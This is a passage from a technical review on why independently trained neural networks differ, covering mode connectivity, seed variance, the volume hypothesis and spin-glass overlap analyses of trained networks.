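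These measurements track weights rather than predictions, and some of the drift may only rescale units without changing the function. They also follow each run separately. A run can descend smoothly into one of several disconnected regions and diffuse there, so easy training does not prove that all runs share a region. The low-loss paths between independently trained networks are more direct evidence of a shared region.

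### Language models

Language models don't belong clearly to either group. The preceding words rarely determine the next one, so even an ideal language model has a cross-entropy loss above zero, like a small network that cannot fit its data.

But a loss above zero does not make a landscape glassy. In the two-feature model, adding random errors with variance $s^2$ to the labels changes the expected loss to

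$$L(w_1,w_2)=c\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2+s^2 .$$

The lowest loss is now $s^2$, but the minima still form the same flat line. A language model could likewise have many flat directions at the lowest loss possible on its data. But engineers often train language models with a penalty on large weights, and in Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks even a modest penalty removed the flat region and produced ageing. We therefore cannot tell from the level of the loss which group a language model belongs to.

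Many language models also see most of their training text only once, so they do not descend a fixed landscape, but progress can still stall. Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a search for a hidden signal in which every step uses fresh random data. The search starts with almost no overlap with the signal, and noise keeps pushing it back because nearly all configurations are unrelated to the signal. Unless the signal is very strong, the time to escape grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper calls this an entropic barrier. A long stall in training could therefore look like trapping in a minimum even when no such minimum exists.

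Both sets of experiments on ageing used image classifiers, and Kerr Winter and Janssen note that their networks differ considerably from transformers in structure and size. A direct test on language models would measure how far the weights move from several points in training, and repeat the measurement at several model sizes. The learning rate would need to stay constant, because lowering it during training, as engineers usually do, slows the weights in a way that could be mistaken for ageing. Li and Shen's matching experiments offer only indirect evidence, and their results for the Pythia and OLMo models support different conclusions.

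## When and why two training runs separate

If separate runs end in separate states (premise 2), there should be a stage of training after which one run can no longer reach another's state. Researchers look for this stage by splitting one run into two.

### Branching a run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps and made two copies. They then finished training both, giving each copy its own order of examples and its own random changes to the images, such as crops and flips. If the copies end at weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ with error rates $\mathcal E(W_1)$ and $\mathcal E(W_2)$, the barrier between them is

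$$\max_{0\le a\le1}\mathcal E\bigl(aW_1+(1-a)W_2\bigr)-\tfrac12\bigl[\mathcal E(W_1)+\mathcal E(W_2)\bigr].$$

Frankle and colleagues called a network stable from step $k$ if this barrier was below 2 percentage points. When they split the run before the first step, only their smallest network was stable. For the others, error on the straight line rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies started from the same weights. All the networks became stable later in training.

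| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 | 20% |

The table uses test error. With training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split the researchers tried.

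Copies that split late also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run after the split. The barriers did not change, so they depend on how far the network had trained before the split.

These results look like what we would expect if a run fell into one valley early and stayed there. But the barriers lie on straight lines between networks, and Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of constant error to connect all their networks. The experiment therefore shows the point in training after which two runs end in the same straight-line region. It doesn't show whether runs that split earlier end in different states.

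### One changed weight

After a split, the two copies train on different batches, and each batch adds to the difference between them. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removed this noise by giving both copies identical batches and disturbing the weights of one copy once. It measured the size of the disturbance relative to the scale of the network's random initial weights.

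For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01% or a change to a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier by the end. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10% produced any barrier.

Reordering the units by weight matching did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies had learned different functions rather than reordered versions of the same one, though they cannot rule out that a better search would find a match. Raising the learning rate more slowly at first and using a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

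Networks that start from pretrained weights are far more stable, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the language tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made some OLMo models less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning runs can therefore separate even when they start from the same pretrained network, which fits the clusters that Juneja and colleagues found.

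### What each source of randomness contributes

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied these choices separately. They trained a 14-layer ResNet 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each row of this table.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement between two runs |
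|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Tiny variations in the processor's arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| The last binary digit of one initial weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

Changing one digit of one weight had nearly as much effect as replacing all the weights. One such pair of runs had accuracies of 41% and 31% after three passes through the data, though both finished at about 90%. The effect was similar on ImageNet but weaker on MNIST, where runs that differed by one digit disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

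If the first four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and varying them all would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured value was 0.26. Two sources, $A$ and $B$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, are enough to show how this can happen.

| Outcome | Standard deviation, only $A$ varies | Only $B$ varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A+B$ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
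| $A\times B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, either source alone can reverse the outcome, so varying the other as well adds nothing. More generally, the variance from two independent sources has three parts,

$$V=V_A+V_B+V_{AB},$$

where $V_{AB}$ comes from their interaction. Varying only $A$ gives $V_A+V_{AB}$ on average, and varying only $B$ gives $V_B+V_{AB}$. Adding these results counts the interaction twice. When training amplifies any small difference until two runs are as different as they are going to get, nearly all the variance is interaction.

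Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million words and word fragments. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two sources contributed independently, the combined figure would have been 0.0105. But each measured figure comes from only five runs and is uncertain by about a third, so these numbers alone do not establish that the two effects overlap. Kim and colleagues also found that combining several models improves predictions almost as much when the models differ in only one of the two sources as when they differ in both.

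The overlap is smaller in image generators. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) scored these models by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Training these models has a third source of randomness, the noise that the loss function adds at every step. Varying only this noise gave a standard deviation of 0.34 in FID. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.29, only the data order 0.22, and all three together 0.44. If the three contributions were independent, the combined figure would have been 0.50.

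Dufour and colleagues also trained 24 models with every seed fixed, so that only tiny arithmetic differences remained. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05, less than the variation from generating a new set of images with a single model. Small differences therefore do not always grow to match the effect of a new seed, at least as measured by FID. FID describes a whole set of images, so it could miss differences between individual ones.

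### Variation after the runs have committed

Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical at first and introduced the randomness later. When they introduced it after 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the standard deviation of accuracy was nearly as high as when the runs differed from the start. It declined only gradually as they waited longer.

Fifty passes are 10% of training, while Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 was stable after 3%. If the 14-layer network becomes stable at a similar stage, runs within one straight-line region of low loss vary almost as much as runs that never shared one. Barriers then could not cause most of the variation, and premise 4 would fail for ordinary test images. But the two studies used different networks and training schedules, and a direct test would measure barriers and disagreement on the same pairs of runs. Kwok and colleagues came closer to this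 by comparing the internal activity of pairs with no barrier between them. The activity still differed, which they attribute to the networks performing differently on individual examples.

### Sensitive paths without many minima

A landscape with many valleys is not necessary for a small difference to become a large one. Consider a model with two weights and the loss

$$L(u,v)=(u^2+v^2-1)^2 .$$

One run starts at $(10^{-8},0)$ and another at $(0,10^{-8})$. Gradient descent with small steps moves each run directly away from the origin, so they end at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a hundred million times farther apart than they began. Halfway along the straight line between the endpoints the loss is 0.25, so the line crosses a barrier. But the minima form a single circle, and the loss stays at zero along a path around it. The landscape therefore has only one state, yet its runs separate much as Kwok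 and colleagues' networks did.

A loss can have many minima without making training sensitive to small changes in the starting point. The loss $1-\cos w$ has a minimum at every multiple of $2\pi$, but runs that start at $w=0.10$ and $w=0.11$ both end at zero if the steps are small, because they start in the same valley.

When Summers and Dinneen changed one digit of a weight in a linear classifier, whose loss is convex, no test prediction changed. In a network with one fully connected hidden layer, the same kind of change gave accuracy a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. A non-convex loss is enough for sensitivity to such small changes, but a non-convex loss need not have separate minima, as the circle shows.

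Physicists measure sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If two runs start a small distance $d(0)$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is at first about

$$d(t)\approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

A positive $\lambda$ means that nearby runs separate exponentially. This trajectory chaos differs from disorder chaos, which is a response to changed couplings.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, measured the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby runs separate, for a network with 64 hidden units learning MNIST digits. Every step used the whole training set, so batch sampling added no noise, and the initial weights differed by at most $10^{-8}$. When the learning rate reached about 7.5, nearly every starting point gave a positive exponent. The network also reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest passes through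 the data at this rate. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 passes and then levelled off.

Runs from almost the same starting point ended close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread out at higher ones. The loss as a function of the weights does not depend on the learning rate, so all these runs had the same landscape, and a larger number of minima cannot explain the wider spread. Jiménez-González and colleagues interpret the endpoints as separate local minima, but runs can also settle at different points in one flat region.

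Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither the distance nor the barrier between their ResNet-20s grew exponentially over training. So small disturbances can have large effects on trained networks without the steady exponential growth that defines chaos.

### Differences that outlast their cause

Once two runs have separated, more training on the same data may not bring them back together. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks, each pair with identical initial weights. One network in each pair learned the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Mutlu then trained both on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

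In 16 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in test accuracy, with both at 97% or higher. At that point, they still gave different answers to 3.1% of test images on average. Mutlu also scored the difference in their internal activity, where 0 means the patterns match, and the average was 0.14. In five pairs that trained together for 50,000 steps, the difference in activity did not fade, and the networks still disagreed on 2.9% of images.

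That is a lot of disagreement for such accurate networks, since their average error rates of 1.5% and 1.7% allow disagreement on at most 3.2% of images. Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks, whose runs differed in every source of randomness, disagreed on only about a third as many images as their error rate allowed. Learning the digits in a different order may therefore cause more disagreement than changing the seed, although the two studies used different networks.

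Barriers could preserve such differences, but the two-feature model keeps its initial differences without any barrier. A ReLU unit can also get stuck on flat ground, without a barrier, if it outputs zero for every training image, because a small change to its weights then has no effect on the loss. Mutlu tested this possibility by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which keeps a small slope where ReLU has none. After 50,000 shared steps, disagreement was 1.4%, compared with 2.6% for ReLU networks trained at the same learning rate. With only five pairs, this is tentative evidence that stuck units preserve part of the history.

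### Does volume select the solution?

Sensitivity explains how runs separate, but not which solutions they reach. According to the volume hypothesis, a run is more likely to learn a function if more weight settings produce it. Let $V_f$ be the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function $f$. If $f$ fits the training set, the predicted probability of learning it is

$$p(f)=\frac{V_f}{\sum_g V_g},$$

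where the sum covers every function that fits. A procedure called guess-and-check has exactly these odds. It draws random weights again and again until a draw fits the training set.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared these odds with those of stochastic gradient descent. Their main network learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function by its answers on 100 test images, so about $10^{30}$ functions were possible. They trained the network up to a million times and used a theory of very wide networks to calculate what random weights would produce.

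The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and random weights. Each function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the probabilities of all possible functions span hundreds of orders of magnitude. The average test error was 1.9% for gradient descent and 1.6% for random weights. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, while the optimiser and its settings make smaller differences.

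The number of functions depends on the size of the test set, even if the loss landscape stays the same, so finding a few tens of functions does not show that there are a few tens of states. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent. If the answers to five of the 100 images are effectively coin tosses and every run answers the rest alike, there are $2^5=32$ functions. With 10,000 images and 500 coin tosses, there would be about $10^{150}$.

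### Guessing weights against gradient descent

The calculation for very wide networks is an approximation, so other researchers have tested guess-and-check directly. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues reported that it generalised about as well as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein argued that this result came from how Chiang and colleagues had set the initial weights and normalised the loss. After correcting for this, they made networks wider or deeper and compared the two methods' average test accuracy among networks with no training errors. They found that gradient descent generalised better, and that only gradient descent benefited from greater width.

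Guessing is practical only for tiny datasets, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples from two classes. Yang and colleagues instead used methods from molecular simulation to estimate volumes for larger datasets. In many of their models, most solutions with low training loss, measured by volume, generalised at least as well as those found by gradient descent.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that dataset size explains the conflict between the earlier experiments, at least for small networks with weights of +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy with 30, 300 and 600 training images, for three architectures and two datasets. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains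 that dataset size should matter on the volume view because a larger training set changes the loss landscape, and with it which minima have the most volume.

The optimiser also provably matters in some cases. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the recovery of a simple matrix from a limited set of measurements. The model multiplies several weight matrices together, and its width is the size of the matrices in the middle. The researchers proved that as the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data. For linear models, this is because the entries of the product become almost independent, so fitting the measurements reveals little about the rest of the matrix. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent from small initial weights can still generalise well. But Alexander and colleagues also proved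 that guess-and-check improves as linear models become deeper, and generalises perfectly in the limit of infinite depth.

Mutlu's results are harder for the volume hypothesis to explain. The odds under guess-and-check depend only on the final training set, not on the order in which a network learned the digits. Supporters can answer that the order changed which images the networks got wrong but hardly changed their accuracy, which is what the hypothesis mainly aims to explain. But a solution to the puzzle about seeds must also explain the individual errors.

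### Why the number of states does not set the odds

On the volume view, the chance that training ends in a state depends on the state's size. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives a similar rule for Langevin dynamics at a suitable temperature, where the probability of ending at a minimum is proportional to its evidence, which is higher for minima with low loss and large volume. Stochastic gradient descent would follow the same rule if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, but the noise changes as the weights change.

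Both views fit into one formula if each state $a$ has a volume $V_a$ and a factor $b_a$ for how much the optimiser favours it:

$$p_a=\frac{V_a\,b_a}{\sum_c V_c\,b_c}.$$

Under the volume hypothesis, every $b_a$ is about 1. Those who emphasise the optimiser expect the $b_a$ to differ greatly and to depend on the learning rate, the starting point and the order of the data.

Suppose a network with $N=1000$ weights has $e^{0.10N}$ narrow states, each with volume $e^{-0.50N}$, and one wide state with volume $e^{-0.35N}$. There are about $10^{43}$ narrow states, but their combined volume is $e^{-0.40N}$. The wide state is larger than all of them together by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. If the probability that a run ends in a state is proportional to the state's volume, two runs will almost certainly both end in the wide state. Premise 1 could then hold for this landscape while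 premise 2 fails.

An optimiser strongly biased towards the narrow states could reverse this result, and one biased towards the wide state would strengthen it. The number of states affects the odds only through the sum in the denominator, so it is of little use without the volumes and the optimiser's biases. The binary perceptron is a proven example, since stable algorithms that reliably find solutions almost never find the typical, isolated ones.

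## Overlaps between independently trained networks

If we treat training runs on the same data as replicas, we can train many networks with different seeds and measure how similar they are. Physicists can compare two spin-glass replicas spin by spin. Comparing networks is harder because two networks that compute the same function can have a low overlap in their weights, and any two accurate networks have a high overlap in their predictions.

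### Measuring the overlap

If two runs end at weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, their weight overlap is

$$q^{w}_{ab}=\frac{w_a\cdot w_b}{|w_a|\,|w_b|}.$$

The ReLU network with two hidden units and its reordered copy compute the same function, but their overlap is only 18/27, or 0.67. The effect is worse in larger networks. When Opus and Lu scrambled the order of the units in a small transformer, its overlap with the original was −0.010. Matching the units first doesn't always restore the overlap to 1, because rescaling can also change the weights without changing the function. Rescaling the first hidden unit by a factor of 10 lowers the overlap with the original to 0.58, and no reordering can bring it back to 1.

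Prediction overlap avoids these problems. For yes-or-no questions with answers $f(x)=\pm1$, it is

$$q^{f}_{ab}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_a(x_i)f_b(x_i),$$

which equals 1 minus twice the disagreement rate. However, two runs that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of inputs, so their overlap is at least 0.96 whether they ended in one state or in two. Prediction overlaps are therefore informative only on inputs that the runs often get wrong.

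Both measures compare separate training runs, unlike the overlaps that Li computed within a spin system built from one trained network.

### Two hundred networks and a tree

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, studied networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 1,024 ReLU units, mainly on MNIST digits. Starting from a trained network, they repeatedly made small random changes to its weights. The loss stayed low at first and then rose, which suggests that the minimum has some width. They also swapped up to 30 pairs of hidden units and measured the loss on the straight line between the original and swapped networks. The loss barrier between them grew with the number of swaps and was lower in wider networks. These barriers do not separate different solutions, because swapping hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged.

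In a third experiment, Liao and colleagues independently trained up to 200 networks of each width and measured the distance between the weights of every pair. With up to 256 hidden units, the distances formed a single peak. With 512 or 1,024 units there were several peaks, but only when the researchers trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent gave one peak at every width. Liao and colleagues concluded that Adam can reach several separate minima and compared the resulting groups to replica symmetry breaking.

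Both optimisers minimised the same loss, so the number of peaks cannot simply be the number of minima. The order of the hidden units is another problem. Liao and colleagues tried to reduce its effect with their clustering algorithm, but the algorithm groups whole networks by similarity and does not reorder the units within each network. Without that reordering, peaks could appear merely because some runs end with larger weights than others. If half the runs had weight vectors of length 10 and half of length 12, all pointing in unrelated directions, the distances between runs would have three peaks, near 14.1, 15.6 and 17.0.

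Liao and colleagues also arranged their networks in a tree by repeatedly merging the closest pair of clusters. For the networks with 256 units, the original distances showed no obvious groups, but the distances between clusters in the tree formed clear blocks. Such blocks can appear without a real hierarchy, because clustering can fit a tree to any data, even random data, as Ciliberti and Marinari (2003) point out in *A Quantitative Clustering Approach to Ultrametricity in Spin Glasses*. Their trees for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model looked fairly similar well below and well above its transition temperature, although only the cold system has replica symmetry breaking. They also had to remove the symmetry that reverses every spin, because it hid the finer structure. Even then, 512 spins were too few to show the full hierarchy unambiguously.

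Replica symmetry breaking of Parisi's kind requires ultrametricity, so in a large system the two longest distances among any three replicas should be equal. Katzgraber, Jörg and colleagues (2012), in *Ultrametric probe of the spin-glass state in a field*, tested this with the ratio

$$K=\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\rm med}}{\text{width of the distance distribution}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\rm med}$ are the longest and middle distances among three configurations. In an ultrametric system, the variance of $K$ should shrink towards zero as the system grows. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model in a weak random field, it fell as the size to the power −0.13, or by about 30% between 32 and 512 spins. Katzgraber and colleagues needed 4,000 sets of couplings at each size to measure this. As a control, they used a spin glass that mathematicians have proved to be replica symmetric, and its variance did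 not fall.

Spin-glass states can form a hierarchy without having the ultrametric structure of Parisi's solution. *Spin Domains Generate Hierarchical Ground State Structure in J=+/-1 Spin Glasses* finds a tree-like structure among the lowest-energy states of a short-range spin glass, but its data are inconsistent with ultrametricity.

### Transformers that learn parities

Ma compares the networks' predictions instead of their weights. The networks are transformers with about 27,000 weights, and their task is to report after each of 11 bits whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Later outputs are harder because they depend on more bits.

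Ma converts each output into a number $\hat\sigma$ between −1 and 1. Its sign is the network's answer and its size is the network's confidence. If $\sigma^{\rm true}$ is the correct answer and $a$ and $b$ are different runs, the three overlaps are

$$m=\langle\hat\sigma_a\,\sigma^{\rm true}\rangle,\qquad q_{\rm self}=\langle\hat\sigma_a^2\rangle,\qquad q_{\rm cross}=\langle\hat\sigma_a\hat\sigma_b\rangle,$$

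with averages over runs, inputs and output positions. Together they distinguish cases that accuracy alone would confuse.

| Behaviour of the runs | $m$ | $q_{\rm self}$ | $q_{\rm cross}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Unsure | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Confident, with the same errors | Well below 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Confident, with different errors | Near 0 | Near 1 | Below $q_{\rm self}$ |

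The gap $q_{\rm self}-q_{\rm cross}$ is exactly the variance of the predictions between runs.

One hundred networks memorised the same 64 strings. On the other 1,984 strings, their accuracy on the last four outputs was 0.50 and their self-overlap was 0.985. The average overlap between runs was 0.235, so two runs gave the same answer about 62% of the time. The networks did better on the early outputs only because the training set contained every combination of the first four bits. On combinations they had not seen, accuracy was near 0.5 at every position.

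The disagreement disappeared with more data. In a separate comparison with six runs at each training-set size, networks trained on 64 examples did no better than chance on the last four outputs, but those trained on 256 were nearly always right and therefore agreed.

The memorising networks are all about equally far apart. Their 4,950 pairwise overlaps lie between 0.066 and 0.442 and do not split into groups. Ma compares this to the random energy model, where different low-energy configurations are also equally unrelated. But below its transition temperature, that model's overlap distribution has a second peak, from pairs of replicas in the same configuration. No pair of networks came close to the self-overlap of 0.985. The random-features model also gives a single peak, even though it is convex and so has no barriers between solutions. Equal distances therefore do not show that barriers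 separate these runs.

### What 64 examples determine

The 64 examples already identify the correct rule if we know that it is a parity, meaning that the answer depends on whether some fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose strings have three bits, and the final answers for 110, 011 and 001 are 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means odd. Let $a_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the subset and 0 if not. The examples then require

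$$a_1+a_2=0,\qquad a_2+a_3=0,\qquad a_3=1 ,$$

with addition modulo 2, so that $1+1=0$. The only solution is $a_1=a_2=a_3=1$, so the rule counts all three bits. Ma checked that the 64 training strings determine the 11-bit rule in the same way, and elementary algebra recovers it exactly.

A transformer can also represent functions that are not parities. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (Ma, 2026) examines a weaker assumption, that the answer is the product of one sign that depends on the first five bits and another that depends on the last six. Each training string then links one of 32 possible beginnings to one of 64 possible endings. The data determine the rule once these links join all 96 beginnings and endings into a single connected group.

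| What the learner assumes about the final output | Strings needed to determine the rule |
|---|---|
| It is a parity of some of the bits | 11, if their equations are independent |
| It is a product of signs from the two parts | About 270 for an even chance, starting from Ma's 64 and adding others at random |
| Nothing | All 2,048 |

The 64 strings are enough to identify the function for a learner that considers only parities, but Ma's transformers can fit them with more than one function. Unlike in the two-feature model, more data of the same kind settles the answers here, because new strings rule out the functions that made the runs disagree.

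Another experiment in the companion paper separates the effect of new data from that of longer training. Ma copied 25 networks that had memorised the 64 strings, then trained one copy of each on 1,216 new strings and the other on the same number of repeats of the old ones. Ma arranged each network's answers in a table, with beginnings as rows and endings as columns, and estimated how many independent patterns it contained. The correct rule has one pattern, and the memorising networks averaged 9.4. After 800 more updates, the copies trained on new strings averaged 6.6 fewer patterns than the copies trained on repeats, which had barely changed. Longer training on the old strings did not lead to the rule, but this could be because training had reached zero error or because barriers stood in the way. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because new strings also change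 the loss. Ma suggests using a simpler model in which researchers could list every function that fits the data, then separate the disagreement that comes from the range of available functions from the disagreement that training adds.

### Networks that lose the rule

With larger training sets, Ma's networks look more like a glass. A run learns the rule, then loses much of it as training continues, and often recovers later. Ma calls the loss a retreat. In a group of 1,200 runs on the same 1,280 examples, some of them repeats, 79% at some point got every output right for at least 80% of strings. After 150 passes through the data, 22% of all the runs had fallen back below 50%, and another 35% had fallen below 50% and recovered. The errors start at the later outputs and spread to earlier ones.

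The 269 runs in retreat differ partly because some have lost more of the rule than others. Two runs that are still right on most outputs overlap more than two that are not, so Ma subtracted each run's average performance at each output position and compared what was left. Clustering a subset of 79 runs gave one group of 66, another of 11 and two single runs. Average similarity was 0.57 and 0.42 within the two groups, and 0.09 between them. Some pairs had opposite strengths, with one run doing better than its own average on inputs where the other did worse.

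Ma tested this tree in four ways.

- **Shuffled similarities.** The correlation between the actual distances and those read from the tree was 0.862. It averaged 0.20 when Ma shuffled the similarities completely, and 0.50 when the shuffling roughly preserved each run's average similarity to the others. In 29% of triples the two smallest similarities were nearly equal, compared with 10–13% after shuffling.
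- **A different definition of retreat.** Changing the accuracy thresholds left 155 runs but hardly affected the fit.
- **A different time.** Of the runs in retreat after 100 passes, only 38% were still in retreat after 150.
- **Comparison with the past.** Within 10 to 25 passes, a run's later outputs resembled its own earlier ones about as little as they resembled another run's.

The first two checks indicate that the pattern is not an artefact of the clustering method. The last two are evidence against interpreting the tree's branches as states of a glass, because the runs do not stay in them. The memorising networks, by contrast, remain far more similar to their own earlier versions than to each other. The tree may not have distinct branches, since similarity falls smoothly as the difference in overall performance grows. Runs that had recovered fitted a tree better than runs in retreat,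 although in one set of recovered runs, 44 of the 49 belonged to a single cluster. A good fit to a tree therefore does not measure how glassy a set of networks is.

Retreat also depends on the optimiser. Ma trained 90 pairs of networks, with the same data, initial weights and batches within each pair. Once a pair had learned the rule, one network kept its learning rate and the other gradually reduced it to 2% of its original value. In the 84 pairs that learned the rule, 56 of the constant-rate networks later retreated, compared with 29 of the falling-rate networks. At the end, 59 constant-rate networks and 79 falling-rate networks had the rule. The loss was the same function of the weights for both networks in a pair, so the number of its minima cannot explain the difference.

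Each group of runs used a single training set, and Ma selected the retreating runs by their accuracy at one moment. The tree fitted worst for the longest strings, but the number of examples did not grow with string length by any fixed rule, so this trend cannot show what would happen in very large systems.

### An attempt with weight overlaps

Opus and Lu looked for a change in weight overlaps during grokking, in which a network that has long fitted its training data suddenly starts to generalise. They trained 64 transformers to add numbers modulo 113, in four groups of 16. Only one group had enough generalising networks for the planned comparison. All 16 networks in that group reached 100% test accuracy, so every prediction overlap was exactly 1 and differences between the networks could appear only in their weights.

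The study was inconclusive. Its matching procedure reordered the units' weights but not their biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum, so the reordered networks no longer computed the same functions as the originals. A check missed this error because it used the same faulty procedure to scramble and restore a network. Every pair also failed to meet the precision requirement that Opus and Lu had set in advance. The spread of the overlaps grew about 5.6-fold after grokking, but that result depends on the faulty matching. Their test for multiple peaks found no clear change, and later simulations indicated that it would have missed changes of the size they considered.

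### What a valid test would need

A test of replica symmetry breaking has to track the overlaps as the system grows. Researchers would enlarge the network and the dataset together at a fixed ratio, then check whether the overlaps still take more than one value and whether $K$ shrinks as it does in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. They would also need a control without replica symmetry breaking, and the random-features model would be a natural choice.

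Comparing the weights of two networks requires matching their units in a way that preserves the function, which is easy to check by comparing a network's outputs before and after. The matching must also remove the effects of rescaling units and of the equivalent changes within attention heads. Even correct matching can mislead if its quality changes during training. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching depends on large weights that appear late in training, so overlaps could seem to rise only because the units have become easier to match. Prediction overlaps on difficult inputs avoid this problem.

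Researchers should compare runs at several fixed training times as well as when each reaches a given accuracy, and check that each run stays closer to its own past than to other runs. They should also repeat the comparison on several training sets, because in a spin glass with replica symmetry breaking the distribution of overlaps differs from one set of couplings to another.

Even then, ordinary training runs do not sample from equilibrium, and replica symmetry breaking is strictly a property of equilibrium. A hierarchy among the trained networks would describe the solutions that one training procedure reaches. Testing whether the loss itself has that structure at equilibrium would require sampling weights with probabilities set by the loss, for instance by running Langevin dynamics until the samples no longer depend on the starting point.
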